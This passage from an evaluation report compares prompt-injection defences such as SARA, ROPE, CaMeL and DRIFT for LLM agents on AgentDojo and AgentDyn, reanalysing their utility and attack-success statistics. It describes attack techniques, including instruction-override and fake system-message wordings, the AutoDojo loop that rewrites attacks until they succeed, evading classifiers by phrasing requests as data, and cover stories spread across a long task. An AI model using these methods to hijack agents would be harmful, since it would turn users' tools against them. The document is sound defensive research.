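SARA used 2.21 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent. About three quarters of the increase came from the models that read tool results and review calls. The rest came from the agent, which had to find another approach after a refusal. On AgentDojo, the ratio was 1.91. These figures come only from runs with an attack. An ordinary run could use fewer tokens, because SARA starts its full review only after a proposed action appears in a tool result.

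CaMeL's utility score is higher under attack than without one, probably because the two averages weight tasks differently. Benign utility counts every user task equally, while utility under attack gives more weight to tasks that the benchmark pairs with more attacks. Comparisons across a row are therefore less reliable than comparisons down a column.

### Why SARA's and ROPE's figures disagree

The ROPE paper also reports results for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn. Without a defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks when there was no attack, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, those figures fell to 36.7% and 0.3%. Readers might conclude from SARA's 56.03% that SARA preserves far more work than ROPE.

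The two sets of tests can't be measuring the same thing, though. CaMeL completes a quarter of the tasks in SARA's tests but none in ROPE's, and attacks on the undefended agent succeed three times as often in ROPE's tests as in SARA's.

The number of tasks probably explains most of the difference in completed work. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks, but *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports 141, with 5,202 attack runs, and doesn't explain why. Using four attack wordings multiplies the attacks but can't create new user tasks. The totals fit if the 141 tasks include the 92 that the paper also used for AgentDojo:

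141 − 92 = 49 tasks

1,338 − 882 = 456 attacks per wording = (34 × 9) + (15 × 10)

The second line uses the number of attacks for one wording in each set. AgentDyn pairs each Shopping or GitHub task with nine attacks and each Daily Life task with ten, so 34 Shopping or GitHub tasks and 15 Daily Life tasks give 456 attacks. For one of the four wordings, the paper reports only 1,188 attacks, which is 306 more than AgentDojo's 882. The 34 Shopping or GitHub tasks would give those 306 attacks (34 × 9) if the researchers had skipped the Daily Life suite for that wording.

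If this reading is right, subtracting the AgentDojo results gives an estimate for the AgentDyn tasks alone. The paper ran each task three times without an attack. The undefended agent succeeded in 275 of 423 runs on the larger set and 200 of 276 on AgentDojo, which leaves 75 of 147, or 51%. The same calculation for other defences gives:

| Defence | SARA's tests, 141 tasks | Estimate for 49 AgentDyn tasks | ROPE's tests, 60 tasks |
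|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | About 51% | 46.7% |
| Tool Filter | 44.2% | About 2% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 25.3% | About 0% | 0.0% |
| SARA | 56.0% | About 36% | Not tested |
| ROPE | Not tested | Not tested | 36.7% |

These estimates are rough. The subtraction gives CaMeL a score slightly below zero, so it can't have done equally well on the AgentDojo tasks in both sets of tests. But the estimates remove most of the disagreement between the two sets. CaMeL completes almost nothing on AgentDyn in either, and SARA and ROPE seem to preserve similar amounts of work. Separate results for each suite would show whether the two sets agree.

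The difference in attack success is probably also due to the wording of the attacks. ROPE's main test used one wording, which presents the attacker's request as an important message. SARA's figure averages that wording with three others, including one that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and one that imitates a system message. If the first wording succeeded about half the time in both tests, the other three would have to average only about 4% to produce SARA's figure. They may be that weak, but differences in configuration could also have contributed. For example, agents stop early more often if a team leaves out the instruction not to ask for confirmation.

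### Why other teams need to repeat the tests

Even careful designers make many choices that can favour their own system when they test it. They can see the benchmark's tasks while they write their rules, and they usually know how to configure their own system better than anyone else's. ROPE's designers reviewed its table of sensitive parameters, which covers the tools in these suites. A company with different tools would have to write its own table and would probably miss something.

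Agreement between papers is also weaker evidence when they share authors. The AgentDyn and ROPE papers have three authors in common, and their utility figures for GPT-4o match to the first decimal place for every defence they both test, which suggests that they report the same runs. The score of zero that both papers give CaMeL is therefore probably a single finding.

A more convincing test would have a separate team write policies for tasks they hadn't seen attacked, spend equal effort on configuring each defence, and publish the results of every run. It would also show how much a defence's score depends on its inventors setting it up. Neither SARA's tests nor ROPE's included the other system.

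### What the small percentages mean

Percentages with two decimal places can make small differences look important. These are the approximate counts behind some of the GPT-4o-mini results:

| Result | Percentage | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against SARA | 0.17% | 9 of 5,202 |
| Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the same tests | 0.12% | 6 of 5,202 |
| Attacks that succeeded against ROPE | 0.3% | 2 of 560 |
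| Tasks completed with ROPE | 36.7% | 22 of 60 |
| Tasks completed with no defence, in ROPE's tests | 46.7% | 28 of 60 |

CaMeL has a lower attack success rate than SARA, but the difference comes from three attacks. A defence that completes 22 of 60 tasks could have a true completion rate anywhere from about 26% to 49%, so a gap of a few points between two defences on AgentDyn is little evidence that one completes more tasks.

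A result of zero also has a margin of error. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p at the usual 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large

| Successful attacks | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 17% |
| 0 of 60 | 4.9% |
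| 0 of 252 | 1.2% |
| 0 of 560 | 0.5% |
| 0 of 3,528 | 0.08% |

The attacks in these benchmarks aren't independent, so the real bounds are wider. AgentDyn gets its 560 attack runs from only 28 injection tasks, and runs that share an injection task may succeed or fail together because they depend on the same gap in a defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests across four models, seven attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against ROPE, and all seven used the same injection task. If each injection task is counted only once, a perfect score on all 28 would be compatible with a defence that fails on up to 10% of injection tasks.

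The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) shows that this assumption can fail. In 16 AgentDojo cases with a small Llama model, a detector let through none of the standard attacks. When the researchers optimised the attack text against the detector, 5 of the 16 attacks succeeded (31%), well above the 17% bound.

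### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Fixed wordings give a defence an easy target, because a real attacker can rewrite text that fails. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automate this:

1. The program starts with attack texts from earlier research and records how often each one succeeds.
2. A language model studies the results and suggests why some texts failed.
3. The model writes a new text with the same goal, and the program tries it on the defended agent.
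4. The program adds the result to its record and repeats the process, six times in total.

The attacker sees only whether an attack worked. It doesn't know which defence is running or what the user asked for. It looks for a single text that works across several user tasks. This is a fair model of someone who leaves text on a public page and waits for different people's agents to read it.

The table combines results from the AutoDojo paper with tests that Ma and colleagues ran for ROPE:

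| Defence | Benchmark | Agent's model | Standard attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| ROPE | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| ROPE | AgentDojo | Qwen3-235B | 4.6% | 5.0% |

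PIGuard flags text that resembles an instruction, so an attacker can get past it by phrasing the request as ordinary data. DRIFT has fixed constraints but also uses models to judge tool results and calls, and those judgements can change with the wording. ROPE's decision about a given value doesn't depend on wording, which is consistent with its nearly unchanged rates. Ma and colleagues also report that AutoDojo had a negligible effect on ROPE in tests on AgentDyn.

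These tests are still mild in some respects. They allow only six rounds, and the ROPE tests used Gemini 3 Flash to write the attacks, whereas the AutoDojo paper used the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. More importantly, AutoDojo changes an attack's wording but keeps its goal. Someone who knew ROPE's rules would choose a goal those rules allow, such as adding a false statement to an email for the right recipient, and these tests don't measure that risk.

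Stronger attackers succeed much more often. The AutoDojo paper by Ma and colleagues describes earlier work in which Nasr and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of each defence, access to the model's weights and a lot of computing power. These attacks brought success rates against many published defences back above 90%. The method is hard to repeat at scale because people often helped create the attacks, and few real attackers have a target's weights. The result is best read as a worst-case estimate of what a defence can withstand.

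### Vague requests are easier to exploit

AutoDojo also sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests state the action and every value. Others state the action but require the agent to find a value, such as the amount on a bill. The vaguest leave the choice of action to a document, as when the bookkeeper tells her agent to do what John's email says.

With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the other two groups. PIGuard seemed to remove this difference, but AutoDojo brought it back, with attacks succeeding in 54.2% of the vaguest cases and 17.3% of the most specific ones.

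DRIFT, Progent and ROPE held every group to 11% or less, partly by blocking legitimate work. When a request names no action, DRIFT and Progent often allow only read-only tools, so the attacker's call and the user's intended call both fail. Only 6 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks in the suites that ROPE's designers used are of this kind, so the exact percentages for this group are uncertain. A company can still use the pattern to decide where an agent needs closer supervision.

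### Attacks spread over a long task

In AgentLAB's long tasks, the attacker places parts of a cover story in the inbox, the calendar and files, so that the harmful call seems to follow naturally from the work. Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on about 250 such attacks for each of three models:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DRIFT | 10.7% | 25.4% |
| Progent | 8.7% | 15.1% |
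| ROPE | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ROPE also stopped every attack with the third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. However long the story is, the attacker's account number still comes from text that the attacker could write. But AgentLAB predates ROPE, so these cases weren't designed to exploit ROPE's gaps. The agent also completed only 40.9% to 47.2% of the users' tasks during the attacks, though this was more than with any other defence that stopped every attack.

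ToolFence's 29.4% on AgentLAB and ROPE's zero came from tests with different models and different sets of attacks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better ROPE is.

### Simulations and live systems

A simulation usually gives the defence accurate information about who wrote each message, but real software may not. In LivePI, the agent framework gave strangers' group-chat messages the same label as the owner's. ROPE's guarantee depends on correct labels, so it would not hold on such a system.

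LivePI's own gate held up only about 1% of calls during ordinary work. This is much less disruption than the defences caused on AgentDyn, but the measures differ. A single refused call can end a long task, so a defence that refuses 1% of calls could stop considerably more than 1% of tasks.

### Which models the tests used

Most of the figures above come from tests on GPT-4o-mini, which came out in July 2024. SARA's other tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. ROPE's tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. AgentDyn tested twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AutoDojo tested models including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro. None of these four papers used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra as the agent.

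Li and colleagues chose older models for their main AgentDyn results because they suspect that developers have trained newer ones on the standard attack wordings, which would hide the defences' weaknesses. Even with no defence, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any defence tested with that model would appear to work. Researchers need stronger attacks to find out what a defence adds to such a model.

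Newer models can still be vulnerable to those stronger attacks. In tests of PACE on AgentDojo, the most successful group of attacks worked every time against an undefended agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna.

A weak model can also look safe. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B only 5.2% of the time on the mixed AgentDyn set, compared with 18.3% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The smaller model got 19% to 35% of its tool calls wrong, so many runs broke down before the attack could take effect.

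The SARA paper argues that better models may also lose less work to a strict defence, because they are better at finding another route after a refusal, but its results are mixed. SARA reduced benign utility by 3.8 percentage points with the small Llama model and by 13.2 with the large one. The large model had more to lose because it completed more tasks without SARA, and it still completed more than the small one with SARA.

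### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo and AgentDyn simulate one user's accounts and don't test whether an agent keeps two customers' data apart. A defence could score perfectly on both and still let the agent open Cedar's invoices because of text in Birch's ticket. The 373-trial hotel experiment tested this, but with different models and methods, so a firm can't combine the experiment's leak rates with the benchmarks' attack success rates.

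The test results also omit leaks that bypass the enforcement point, such as those through remote images and link previews. A benchmark that inspects only the simulated accounts and files would not detect them. SARA's count of successful attacks excludes unauthorised reads as well.

The benchmarks also end when the task ends, so they can't show whether an address that the agent saved on Monday causes a bad payment on Thursday, or whether a user who has approved fifty harmless requests will approve a harmful one. Every attack run contains an attack, so the attack success rate doesn't measure how often a firm's agents will face one. At a success rate of 0.3%, a firm that receives 10,000 tickets a month would expect about 30 successful attacks if every ticket were malicious, and far fewer if only one in a thousand were. However, an attacker who finds wording that works can send it again.
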